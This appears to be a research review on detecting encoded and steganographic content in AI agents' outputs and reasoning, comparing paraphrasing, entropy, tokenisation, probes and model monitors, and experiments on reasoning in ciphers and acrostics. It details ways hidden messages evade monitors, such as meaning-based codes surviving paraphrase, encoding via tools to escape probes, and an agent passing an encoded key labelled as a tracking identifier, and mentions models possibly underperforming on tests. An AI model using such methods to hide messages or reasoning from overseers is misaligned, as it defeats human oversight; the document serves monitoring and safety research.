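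In a third experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a backdoor, a deliberate fault triggered by one secret input. After 5,000 training examples, the trained model recovered the secret input from the reasoning 87% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary GPT-4.1 and 30% for GPT-5. The normalised gap for GPT-5 was 0.65, and rose to 1.00 after 6,000 examples.

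That last figure is less impressive than it looks. By then the trained model could recover the secret only 24% of the time, so the text held little information for any reader. GPT-5 had also often returned an empty reply when given the cipher, perhaps because of its safety training. An overseer relying on the gap alone would have mistaken these refusals for an inability to decode. The ordinary GPT-4.1 may have done well because it came from the same family as the trained model, or because the cipher left digits unchanged and the secret inputs were mostly numbers.

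Strengthening the sentinel reduced the gap, as expected, and giving it more time to reason helped it work out the codewords. A paraphraser trained specifically to close the gap without making the receiver's answers worse did better still. It cut the normalised gap on the larger code from 0.93 to 0.06 by putting the codewords back into ordinary language. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the receiver's answers left the gap at 0.91.

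The researchers also trained a model to summarise loan applications in a favourable or unfavourable tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning the nationality. Both the trained model and an untrained one could then predict the loan decision about 88% of the time, so the trained model had no advantage. The summaries conveyed the effect of nationality, but any capable reader could detect it.

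### How the methods compare

Anwar and colleagues tested both paraphrasing and the gap on the same material. They trained a model to hide nationality in loan summaries in six ways, two based on formatting, two on wording and two on meaning, such as presenting the same facts in a good or bad light. The trained model could decode all six perfectly. After a paraphrase using instructions adapted from Roger's, it could still decode five of them at least 84% of the time. More aggressive instructions disrupted the codes based on formatting and wording but had little effect on those based on meaning, which remained readable at least 95% of the time.

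The aggressive paraphrases also damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries, in one case turning annual expenses into monthly ones. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the paraphraser removed a code or that it removed a fact the model needed. Unchanged accuracy is also ambiguous, because there may have been no code or the code may have survived.

The gap ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points across the six codes. One of the largest gaps arose partly because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries in that case, and its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote them in its own words. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had planted the codes themselves and so knew who could read them and what they were about.

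Another common approach is to ask a language model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. This takes little compute and needs no task or second reader, but it works only if hidden messages look odd. Roger and Greenblatt found that such a judge could rule out blatant schemes, but a scheme that first checked its output against the judge still got an average of two bits per answer past both the judge and a paraphraser.

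| Method | What it needs | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison with innocent text | A reliable sample of innocent text | Messages that match the sample's distribution |
| Model judge | A model that can recognise odd text | Hidden messages in normal-looking text; harmless oddities may raise false alarms |
| Paraphrase test | A paraphraser that removes codes and keeps the meaning | Codes carried by the meaning; damage to the content may look like a code |
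| Steganographic gap | A task with known answers, a reader who can decode and a comparable one who cannot | Messages irrelevant to the task; a weak sentinel may create a false gap |

Adding more tasks cannot remove the gap's dependence on the task. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, there is a hidden message that shows no gap on any of them but still helps the receiver with a task not on the list. Longer lists miss fewer such messages, so an overseer should choose tasks that reflect the harms that matter most. A model that knew about the test could also shrink the gap by deliberately doing badly as the receiver.

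### What a search for visible encoding can cover

Ways of encoding a message range from base64, which is easy to notice, to perfect steganography, in which transcripts with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. A monitor that flags visible encoding in 2% of innocent transcripts would also flag 2% of transcripts containing perfectly hidden messages. Those flags would be unrelated to the hidden messages, and making the monitor better at recognising base64 or ciphers would not change this.

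Many cases fall between these extremes. The codewords in the coin puzzle are ordinary English, so a search for encoded strings would miss them, but a person would wonder why a coin had landed on "Moon". Codes in the tone of a loan summary are even harder to notice in a single document, although comparing many summaries might reveal the pattern.

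## How encoded strings are found, and how well the methods work

Detectors for visible encoding vary enormously in how much compute they need. The lightest check which characters a string contains, while the heaviest have a language model read the text and try to decode it. It therefore makes sense to run the light tests on everything and the heavy ones on what those flag. But a string the light tests miss never reaches the language model, which is better at recognizing encoded text.

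### Patterns and character entropy

The simplest detector looks for runs of characters from an encoding's alphabet. For base64, it might flag any unbroken run of at least 24 letters, digits, plus signs and slashes whose length is a multiple of four. This catches nearly every intact block of base64, but it also flags many strings that nobody encoded. The file path "src/components/buttons/secondary" is 32 characters long and contains only letters and slashes, so it is valid base64. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, gives each saved change a 40-character identifier that is also valid base64.

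A second test measures how evenly a string uses its characters. Shannon's entropy formula gives the answer in bits per character:

```
H = − sum over the characters i in the string of  p_i × log2(p_i)

p_i = share of the string's characters that are i
```

Encoding usually raises a string's entropy per character. *Towards the Detection of Malicious Java Packages* (2022) gives the example of "bash", which has an entropy of 2 bits, and its base64 form "YmFzaA==", which has 2.75. The maximum depends on the size of the alphabet. Base64 uses 64 characters and can reach log2(64) = 6 bits per character, while hexadecimal uses 16 (0 to 9 and a to f) and can reach only log2(16) = 4.

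The length of the string sets another limit. A 20-character string has at most 20 different characters, so its entropy cannot exceed log2(20), or about 4.3 bits. A scanner that flags anything above 4.5 bits will therefore never flag a string of that length, even a perfectly random one. It will never flag hexadecimal of any length either. Random base64 also falls well short of 6 bits until the string is long, because some characters repeat by chance and others don't appear:

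| Length of random base64 string | Highest possible entropy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 characters | 4.3 bits | about 4.0 bits |
| 32 characters | 5.0 bits | about 4.6 bits |
| 40 characters | 5.3 bits | about 4.8 bits |

The file path above scores about 3.7 bits, so a threshold chosen for 32-character strings would probably not flag it. *Fingerprinting Cryptographic Protocols with Key Exchange using an Entropy Measure* (2017) sets thresholds this way, using the average and spread of entropy across many random strings of the same length. Short strings are still difficult to classify, and *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013) found that using entropy to reliably distinguish base64-encoded random data from plain text took at least 100 bytes of data.

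### What scanners for leaked passwords get wrong

The closest use of these two tests with good performance data is in software security. Developers sometimes publish code containing passwords and access keys, known as secrets, and scanners search for them using patterns and entropy. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on 818 public code repositories. Earlier researchers had labelled 97,479 candidate secrets in these repositories by hand, of which 15,084 were real. Five of the nine results show the range of performance. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of distinct secrets that the scanner found at least once.

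| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's own scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| An unnamed commercial tool | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | under 1% | 67% |

No scanner did well on both measures, even though SpectralOps and the unnamed tool used machine learning. Basak and colleagues inspected samples of the false alarms and found that many came from overly broad search patterns. One scanner treated any name ending in "key" or "token" as a secret, so it reported the placeholder "testkey". Another looked for GitLab access tokens and reported part of a web address, "add-a-file-using-the-", because it had the right length and the word "gitlab" appeared nearby.

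Entropy caused false alarms too. Basak and colleagues compare "ThisIsAReallyLongString" with a random-looking string of 47 letters and digits. By Shannon's formula the first scores 4.09 bits and the second 4.11, so no threshold could usefully separate them. (The paper gives the two scores the other way round, but they are nearly equal either way.)

Results on made-up test material can be misleading. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes running a scanner on 292,527 lines of real code from four open-source projects. The scanner reported ten secrets, all false positives. Six were copies of a documentation template showing where a password should go, and three were dummy passwords in worked examples. The last was a list of the characters allowed in web addresses, which has the highest entropy possible for its length because each character appears exactly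 once.

An agent's transcript may contain any of these look-alikes, as well as others:

- Hashes are fixed-length fingerprints of files or other data, usually written in hexadecimal. They look random, and there is no message in them to decode.
- Access tokens are often random by design, and some are base64 already. Many web tokens start with "eyJ", which is how base64 renders the opening characters of a common data format.
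- Embedded images can add thousands of characters of base64 to a web page. An image in the PNG format always starts with "iVBORw0KGgo" when encoded.
- Minified code is program text stripped of spaces and meaningful names so that it loads faster. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that entropy tests on minified JavaScript also pick up hashed file names and deliberately scrambled library code.
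- Compressed files have had most of their regularities removed, which leaves them looking much like encrypted ones.
- Text in other scripts, such as Chinese or Arabic, can trip tests that someone calibrated on English.
- Genetic sequences are long runs of A, C, G and T. All four letters belong to the base64 alphabet, so a pattern matcher will flag them, although their entropy cannot exceed 2 bits.

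Scanners do much better when they consider the context around a string. *Secrets That Survive Everything* recommends checking the name attached to a random-looking string, because one labelled "clientSecret" is far more likely to be a credential than one with no label. *AssetHarvester* (2024) describes a tool that uses the surrounding code to match database passwords with the databases they open. The tool reached 92% precision and 90% recall, while the nine scanners that Basak and colleagues had tested on the same kind of secret had precision below 50% and recall below 41%.

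Ding, Khakshoor and colleagues (2020), in *Sniffing for Codebase Secret Leaks with Known Production Secrets in Industry*, search for an organisation's actual secrets instead of guessing what a secret looks like. An overseer who knows which credentials an agent could reach could search for their encoded forms. Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so a given password has three possible encodings, depending on where in a group of three it begins. A match would be strong evidence that the credential is in the text, but the search would miss anything else the agent had encoded.

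Scanner precision is only a rough guide to how well a monitor for encoded text would perform. Precision depends partly on how common secrets are in the code, just as the base rate matters to an overseer. Scanning is also easier, because it only requires establishing what a string is, not why someone wrote it.

### Letter frequencies and compressibility

Entropy cannot detect a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another. If every E becomes an R, the count for E passes to R and the formula gives the same result as before. But the wrong letters are now common. In 1,000 letters of English, E appears about 127 times and Z about once. After Rot13, R appears about 127 times and Z about 24 times, because Z now stands for M. A standard statistic, chi-squared, adds up the mismatches:

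```
chi-squared = sum over the 26 letters of  (observed count − expected count)² / expected count
```

A program can undo each of the 25 possible shifts in turn and keep the one with the lowest chi-squared. If that one fits English well and the original did not, the text is very likely a shift cipher. For substitutions that follow no regular shift, the index of coincidence is more useful. It is the chance that two letters picked at random from the text are the same:

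```
index of coincidence = sum over letters of  n_i × (n_i − 1) / ( N × (N − 1) )

n_i = number of times letter i appears,  N = total number of letters
```

The index of coincidence is about 6.7% for English and 3.8% for evenly spread letters, and no letter-for-letter substitution changes it. A text with an index close to that of English but different common letters is therefore suspicious, though it may be in another language. These tests need a fair amount of text, and they all miss reversed English because reversing a text doesn't change its letter counts.

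Compressibility is a broader test for hidden regularity. The detector compresses the text and divides the compressed size by the original size. Long passages of English usually shrink by more than half, while encrypted bytes hardly shrink at all. Encrypted bytes written in base64 can shrink to about 75% of their encoded size, because each eight-bit character carries only six bits of data. In hexadecimal, they can shrink to about 50%. The test also detects some repetition that an entropy test misses. A list of the 64 base64 characters repeated ten times has an entropy of exactly 6 bits per character, but compresses to little more than the size of one copy.

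It is poor at telling encrypted data from data that is already compressed. Entropy has the same weakness. In averages that *Wavelet decomposition of software entropy reveals symptoms of malicious code* (2016) quotes from an earlier study, plain text had 4.34 bits per byte out of a maximum of 8, compressed programs 6.80 and encrypted programs 7.17.

Properly compressed data in an agent's transcript probably came from a program, since language models are bad at compressing data without tools. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested 15 models on four compression algorithms, and none could carry out Huffman coding, a standard method that gives common symbols shorter codes. An overseer who finds compressed data can therefore look for the original in the tool call that likely produced it.

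### Improbability under a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each token, so it can also measure how surprising a text is. The usual measure is perplexity:

```
perplexity = 2 ^ ( −(1/N) × sum over tokens i of log2 p(token i | earlier tokens) )
```

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Perplexity has done badly at detecting encoded text in tests, although such text ought to score high. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) found that perplexity alone, measured with three small models, did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from encoded ones. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity on replies in which attackers had tried to make a model encode data with base64, hexadecimal, Rot13 and five other methods. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen encoded text scores higher than a randomly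 chosen innocent one, was 0.518, barely better than guessing. The share of digits in the text, which takes very little compute to measure, had an AUC of 0.874. Perplexity may fail because models have learned the regularities of common encodings, while plenty of innocent text is full of rare names and numbers.

Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, propose a measure that takes less computation, the average number of characters per token. Before a model reads text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Common words get a single token, but encoded text breaks into short fragments because few of its strings were frequent enough to be included in the vocabulary. In one example, a 613-character passage from a speech by Martin Luther King took 128 tokens in English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 after a shift cipher (2.1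 characters per token). The best threshold for separating encoded from ordinary text with that tokeniser was 2.92.

The method was more than 99% accurate with all four tokenisers the researchers tried, across roughly 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. It worked on text as short as about three tokens, so a sliding window can pick out an encoded fragment within normal prose. But the unencoded examples were English prompts, and the method misclassified Chinese and Arabic text until the researchers added a second tokeniser to recognise other scripts. They did not test it on hashes or minified code, which also break into short tokens and are much more common in an agent's transcript than in a typical prompt.

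Revankar and colleagues also trained detectors on eight of nine kinds of encoding and tested them on the ninth. A text classifier had an average AUC of 0.846, but its worst result was 0.295, so in that case it usually ranked innocent text as more suspicious than the unfamiliar encoding. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, averaged 0.997.

The probe raised no false alarms on 1,489 ordinary replies. On innocent tasks that involved encoding, such as explaining how base64 works, its false positive rate was 0% for one model, 18.8% for another and 100% for a third. Recalibrating it with 200 extra examples lowered the 18.8% rate to 5%. A probe can therefore flag encoding, or even discussion of encoding, whether or not the model is trying to hide something.

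Agents are also harder for probes to monitor because they can use a program to do the encoding. In tests with 81 attacks on an agent, the probe caught 31 and the agent refused 27. In the other 23, the agent passed the work to a tool, so there was no encoding inside the model to detect. A second reading, taken just before the model began to write, caught 19 of those 23. Both readings require access to the model's internals, which outside customers normally lack.

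### Decoding by program

A program can also try to decode every candidate string and check whether the result makes sense. Text may have more than one layer of encoding, so the program has to repeat the process. For example, "VFdGdQ==" decodes to "TWFu", which in turn decodes to "Man". The program stops when it reaches readable text or a known file type, when no decoder works, or when it hits a set number of layers. Decoding resolves many false alarms from the faster tests. The file path "src/components/buttons/secondary" decodes to gibberish, and a PNG image can be recognized by its first few bytes. The program must still guard against false matches, because trying many decoders on short strings can produce a message by chance.

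Decoders of this kind find only the encodings they were built to find. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to hide short phrases in 7,200 ordinary-looking replies, following one of six rules such as base64 or binary. A program that already knew each phrase searched the replies and found 3,331 of the phrases. After reading some of the replies, the researchers added six procedures for patterns that the rules had not mentioned, such as messages encoded in word lengths, and the program found another 706. It still missed 946 phrases that the models had successfully read back. When Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash followed the binary rule, the original program found nothing in its 400 replies, although the model itself recovered 331 of the phrases.

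A program also handles errors badly. If a model leaves out one character while writing base64, every later group shifts and the rest decodes to nonsense. A reader that tolerates such errors might still understand the text.

### Base64Bench and models that decode by reading

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, published *Base64Bench*, a test of how well language models encode and decode base64 without tools or written reasoning. He had asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a fictional transcript of a misbehaving agent, and the model included a long block of base64 supposed to contain credentials. No program had run, so the model must have produced the encoding itself. The block decoded to almost the right text, but errors in the key would have made it useless.

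The benchmark has 1,700 short and long texts of 34 types, from common words and error messages to imitation passwords and random strings. Each model had to encode every text and decode its base64 form, making 3,400 tasks. Barton-Cooper scored the answers by how many single-character edits would turn them into the correct text, which distinguishes a near miss from nonsense. Encoding attempts that were not valid base64 scored zero.

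| Model | Perfect answers | Answers at least 95% similar |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.9% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 65.8% | not stated |

Most models decoded better than they encoded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly encoded random strings of about 130 characters 42% of the time and decoded them 58% of the time. It could not have memorised such strings, so it must have learned some of the method. Small models seemed to rely on memory, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B managed only some common words. No model could encode the longest random strings, of about 1,700 characters or more. The results exclude three of Anthropic's strongest models at the time because they refused the task or triggered safety filters too often. A monitor that behaved the same way might refuse to read the text an overseer was worried about.

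These scores cover models from 2025 and earlier. In a newer test, Tailor and colleagues gave texts containing plain base64 or hexadecimal strings to three small models from 2026 and let them reason before answering. Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash each decoded 86 or 87 of the 87 base64 strings and between 53 and 55 of the 56 hexadecimal ones. Larger models probably do at least as well. But the task was much easier than Base64Bench, because the hidden phrases were at most 20 characters long and the models had been told which encoding to look for.

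The models differed sharply on less direct encodings. On 158 texts in which odd and even word lengths stood for binary digits, Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered the hidden phrase in 157, GPT-5.4-mini in 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 in one. Gemini had written nearly all of these texts, which may have helped it. On a set of 72 texts with various hidden patterns, explaining where to look raised Claude-Haiku-4.5's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30.

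Models also tend to decode what they expect to find. When the researchers changed one character of a hidden phrase, Gemini-3.5-Flash still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases. It read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us", for example. This makes a model more tolerant of errors than a decoding program, but an overseer should confirm the model's reading with such a program where one exists.

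### When the monitor is weaker than the agent

Developers may prefer an older or smaller model as a monitor because it is cheaper and they have more reason to trust it, but it may be unable to decode what the agent writes. Barton-Cooper imagines an agent that includes an encoded key in an outgoing message and labels it a random tracking identifier. The agent encodes the key without using a tool or mentioning the encoding in its reasoning, so the transcript contains no other sign of it. A monitor that cannot decode base64 would find the label as plausible as any other explanation.

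This weakness is easy to fix for base64, since a program can decode the block before the monitor reads it, but someone has to set that up. Barton-Cooper doubts that even a monitor able to read base64 will always notice and decode an encoded string without instructions to do so.

Less common ciphers are harder to handle because there may be no ready-made decoder. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found that 2024 models could decode only ciphers common in their training data. They failed on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare online and takes nearly eight times as many tokens as plain text. A monitor can still flag an unfamiliar cipher as unreadable, but it might flag a hash or an access token for the same reason.

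A monitor may also notice that a text is odd without being able to decode it. Tailor and colleagues had a model rate the replies for suspiciousness without telling it about any hidden message. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.98 for Gemini-3.5-Flash's replies that encoded binary digits in word lengths, which made the prose stilted, and 0.72 for those that encoded them in the first letters of words.

| Detector | Encoded text it tends to miss | Innocent text that sets it off |
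|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Ciphers in ordinary letters; strings broken up by spacing | File paths, hashes, genetic sequences |
| Character entropy | Short strings, hexadecimal, substitution ciphers | Access tokens, embedded images, lists of characters |
| Letter frequencies | Short passages, reversed text | Other languages, code |
| Compressibility | Short strings, substitution ciphers | Compressed files, embedded images |
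| Perplexity | Encodings the model finds predictable; fluent text with a hidden message | Rare names, numbers |
| Characters per token | Codes made of ordinary words | Other scripts; probably hashes and minified code |
| Probe of activations | Text that a tool encoded | Explanations of encoding |
| Repeated decoding | Unknown rules, base64 with missing characters | Images and tokens that really are base64 |
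| Model as reader | Unfamiliar ciphers, long random strings | Stilted prose, random identifiers |

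## Experiments on whether models can reason in ciphers

Detecting a cipher in a chain of thought does not show whether the model used it to reason. Experiments on how well models can reason in ciphers help to answer that question. Suppose a model gets much worse at hard problems when it has to reason in a certain cipher, but a transcript shows it solving such a problem with only that cipher in its chain of thought. The model then probably did little of its reasoning in the cipher text. It may have found the answer without writing out its reasoning, reasoned somewhere the overseer has not looked, or produced the strange text as a by-product of its training.

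Some invented figures make this more precise. A model solves 30% of a set of problems when it has to answer at once and 90% when it reasons in English. It solves 80% when it reasons in a common cipher and 35% when it reasons in a rare one. The share of its correct answers that depended on the written text is then:

```
share = (accuracy with the text − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the text

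English:        (90 − 30) / 90 = 67%
common cipher:  (80 − 30) / 80 = 63%
rare cipher:    (35 − 30) / 35 = 14%
```

This calculation assumes that writing the text never makes the model get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. If it sometimes does, the share is higher. The calculation also applies only to reasoning. A model that cannot reason in base64 could still use it to pass on a password, because encoding a known string takes no problem-solving.

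### Translating a cipher and reasoning in it

Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, measured this loss of skill for 28 ciphers. They had up to ten models reason in each cipher, both by prompting them and by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on examples. They used accuracy on maths problems to measure reasoning ability.

The models could often translate a cipher into English accurately, yet their accuracy on maths could drop significantly when they reasoned in the same cipher. Even frontier models, the most capable at the time, struggled to reason in lesser-known ciphers, though they reasoned accurately in well-known ones such as Rot13. Translation is probably easier because the model only has to change the form of an existing text, whereas reasoning in a cipher requires it to work out the next step and write it in unfamiliar symbols at the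 same time.

Exposure to a cipher during training also seems to help. Guo and colleagues found that models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. People have used Rot13 on internet forums for decades to hide jokes and puzzle answers, so models have seen plenty of it. Base64 is also very common, but it is less convenient to reason in because the base64 form of a word varies with its position, while Rot13 always turns a given word into the same string. In an informal test, OpenAI's GPT-4o became much worse at addition when it worked in base64.

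Ciphered reasoning improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data, so a model is unlikely to become good at reasoning in an obscure cipher after a few stray examples. If exposure to ciphered text causes the ability, developers could also limit it by keeping that text out of the training data. However, the correlation between how common a cipher is in pretraining data and how well models reason in it does not prove that exposure is the cause, since the common ciphers may also be simpler.

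If models can translate more ciphers than they can reason in, as these results suggest, a monitor about as capable as the agent should be able to read most of the ciphers the agent could reason in. Rot13 is the clearest case, because models reason well in it and a one-line program can decode it. A much weaker monitor would lose this advantage.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, found that prompting alone may not be enough to make a model reason even in Rot13. When asked for the capital of Hawaii, four open models, including DeepSeek-R1, could not reason coherently in the cipher, although Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku could. Fang and Marks then fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on about 85,500 examples of its own reasoning converted to Rot13. The training took around 25 hours on five high-end chips, which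 many other groups could afford.

One experiment tested the model on 50 questions that each needed two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. Its Rot13 reasoning identified the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. Working out the state requires knowing the person, yet the model sometimes wrote the right state without the right name. In those cases it must have guessed the state or identified the person without writing the name down.

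The cipher did little to hide the model's reasoning from someone who could inspect its activations. Fang and Marks used the logit lens, a technique that converts the activations of a middle layer into the word they come closest to predicting. In the later middle layers, that word was often the English for the Rot13 word the model was about to complete. A small language model could turn the resulting words into a readable account, and the method required no knowledge of the cipher. The method may work less well on a code a model develops for itself. This model had learned from translations of English reasoning, which may be why its middle layers still represented English.

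### Reasoning hidden in ordinary prose

Karpov tested a harder task, hiding the reasoning for one problem inside a natural-looking answer to an unrelated question. The model has to compute an intermediate result and embed it in prose that still makes sense. The hiding method was an acrostic, in which the first letters of successive sentences spell out the message. Karpov also tried encoding messages in the spacing between words and in invisible characters, but every model he tested on these methods did very badly.

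Karpov tested five models from Anthropic and OpenAI on both skills together. The hidden problems were arithmetic expressions, long additions, equations and mazes. He set the difficulty separately for each model, aiming for problems that it solved about 90% of the time with open reasoning and about 30% of the time without any. He then kept only the problems that the model had solved with reasoning and failed without it, because a hidden channel could help only on those.

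A hidden solution counted as a success only if it reached the right answer and a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not detect it. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it wrote 400 full stops first. The full stops carry no information but give the model more tokens over which to compute, so they show how much of any improvement comes from the extra length alone.

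The success rate was at most 11% in all 18 combinations of model and problem type, and zero in most of them. Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, and some refused. Others wrote acrostics that decoded to nothing coherent, or encoded something and still got the problem wrong. Karpov also counted the problems on which only one of the two methods, hidden reasoning or full stops, produced a right answer:

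| Model | Only hidden reasoning worked | Only full stops worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Karpov concludes that the full stops were the better method throughout. This is clearly true for Anthropic's models, but a split of 11 to 14 could easily arise by chance if the two methods were equally good. The comparison also put hidden reasoning at a slight disadvantage, because it counted only if it escaped the monitor, while a row of 400 full stops counted either way. The figures do support the weaker claim that hiding the reasoning gave no model a clear advantage over writing nothing meaningful.

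Embedding a message was much easier when the model did not have to work anything out. In a separate test, Karpov gave 34 models a sequence of numbers to hide, with a letter standing for each digit. When asked whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote eight sensible sentences that began with D, M, T, P, C, R, F and B, which in that trial stood for the digits 1 to 8.

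With four digits to hide, Opus 4.5 got 92% of the numbers right and the whole sequence right 54% of the time. With 16 digits, it got only 29% of the numbers right, and hardly any model completed a sequence that long. Numbers of two or three digits caused most of the errors. When every number had a single digit, Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight without a mistake. In Opus 4.5's single-digit trials, the monitor caught about 1% of the encoded replies.

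An overseer can therefore be fairly confident that these models were not solving hard problems in acrostics, but much less confident that a reply about coffee has no short number hidden in it. An agent that has found a four-digit access code may only need to pass on that number.

The ability to embed a message has risen across generations of Anthropic's models. Averaged over all sequence lengths, the share of numbers that each model hid correctly was:

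- 43% for Claude Opus 4, 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5
- 9% for Claude Haiku 3 and 20% for Haiku 4.5

OpenAI's models did not follow this trend. GPT-4.1 scored 31%, higher than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused but then partly encoded the sequence. Refusals make it hard to tell whether ability is still rising. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, refused in the preliminary screening, so Karpov left it out of the reasoning test. His results show an upward trend for embedding but not for hidden reasoning.

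Karpov used only prompting, so his results do not show what fine-tuning could achieve. He also chose the hiding methods himself, and a model might find one that works better.

### Text that helps without meaning anything

One complication in Karpov's experiment is that models often solved problems after writing full stops that they had failed when they answered at once. Every extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, whatever the token is. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, reports a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ("no-CoT" means without a written chain of thought). Astra got 77% of competition maths problems right when it had to answer immediately. Placing the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points. On a set of numerical questions about scheming, however, placing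 just ten such numbers after the question lowered its accuracy by 14 points.

In a one-week project, researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to reason in rhyme, in short words or with a small vocabulary, and deleted any reasoning that broke the rule. The models still did better than they did without reasoning. Reasoning only in numbers didn't help on a set of factual questions, partly because the models tended to mistake an intermediate number for the final answer.

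The researchers then blocked every token except emoji in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Its accuracy on school maths was again higher than with no reasoning, but few of the emoji sequences had any apparent connection to the problem. The researchers' best guess was that the model benefited from the extra computation.

An unreadable passage may therefore help a model reach an answer without containing a message. If an overseer knows only that the model does better with the passage than without it, they cannot tell whether the passage contains a message, and the share calculated from the invented figures would count both cases as reasoning. Replacing the passage with filler of the same length would help to distinguish them. If the answers stay as good, the content of the passage probably didn't contribute to them.

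### Reasoning that pretends to be about something else

A model could also keep its reasoning in plain English and disguise the subject. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model had to solve a hard science question while making its reasoning look like work in another science. For example, reasoning about a physics problem on magnets became a laboratory procedure for making chemical compounds. METR used 152 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done more than 50% better with reasoning than without it, so the models probably needed to write out some reasoning to answer them.

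Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o could not evade the monitors without a heavy loss of accuracy. Google DeepMind had found the same for its Gemini models. Even a weak monitor, the small model GPT-4o-mini, had an average AUC of 0.82 against the best disguise, and OpenAI's o3 reached 0.94.

These figures apply to models that wrote their reasoning as part of the answer. When METR turned on the separate reasoning mode, the monitors caught the Claude models nearly every time, because the models began by writing out their plan to disguise the subject. METR attributes this to training that does not reward models for following instructions inside their reasoning. It also warns that the result may not hold for a model with subtler aims of its own, or for one trained with a monitor on its reasoning.

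The monitors also raised false alarms. One reported 75% confidence that an ordinary biology answer contained hidden chemistry, because the answer mentioned two chemicals that biologists use to preserve samples. Some monitors flagged hidden reasoning much more readily than others, so METR had to adjust each monitor's threshold separately to bring its false positive rate close to 5%.

### Objections to the inference

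All these experiments used tasks with answers that are easy to check, and most used maths. Accuracy on maths alone is not enough to show how well a model could plan in a cipher. Maths results may overstate how much a cipher would hamper an agent, because a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation, while a plan to copy a file and delete a log can still work despite some errors. Maths could also make a cipher look easier than it is, because Rot13 leaves the digits readable.

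The 28 ciphers tested are only some of the possible ones. Most well-known ciphers were designed for people, and a model might do better with a scheme based on its own tokens or associations. Guo and colleagues' results make it unlikely that a model could adopt an obscure cipher on request and keep its full ability. The results are less reassuring about a private code that develops over long training, because the model would have had practice using it.

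A low score can also reflect unwillingness. The models in Karpov's experiments sometimes refused outright, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task. A model could also do badly on purpose if it suspected a test, and recent models often suspect one. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Neither observation shows that the models deliberately underperformed, but failure is weaker evidence of inability when a model suspects it is being tested.

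The inference fails on tasks that need no written reasoning. If a model solves 95% of a set of problems when it answers at once, it doesn't need to reason in writing to solve them, whether in cipher or in plain English, so an overseer learns nothing about the cipher from its success. The inference is useful only for tasks beyond what the model can do without writing, and that limit has changed considerably in 2026.

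### Newer models can do more without writing

Guo and colleagues' results first appeared in 2025, and the newest models in Karpov's reasoning test were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so both sets of results predate GPT-6 Astra. The September analysis compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on tasks that both had to do without written reasoning. It covers several abilities that bear on ciphers:

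| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Looking up a chain of linked facts | 63% | 100% |
| Encoding a hidden message | 74% | 75% |
| Decoding a hidden message | 92% | 92% |

Astra was far better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, but hardly any better at hiding messages. The analysis did not repeat Guo and colleagues' experiment, so Astra may still be better than older models at reasoning in ciphers. But a model that can do more reasoning without writing it out has less need for a cipher to hide it, so encoded text should become a less informative sign of hidden reasoning on moderately difficult tasks.

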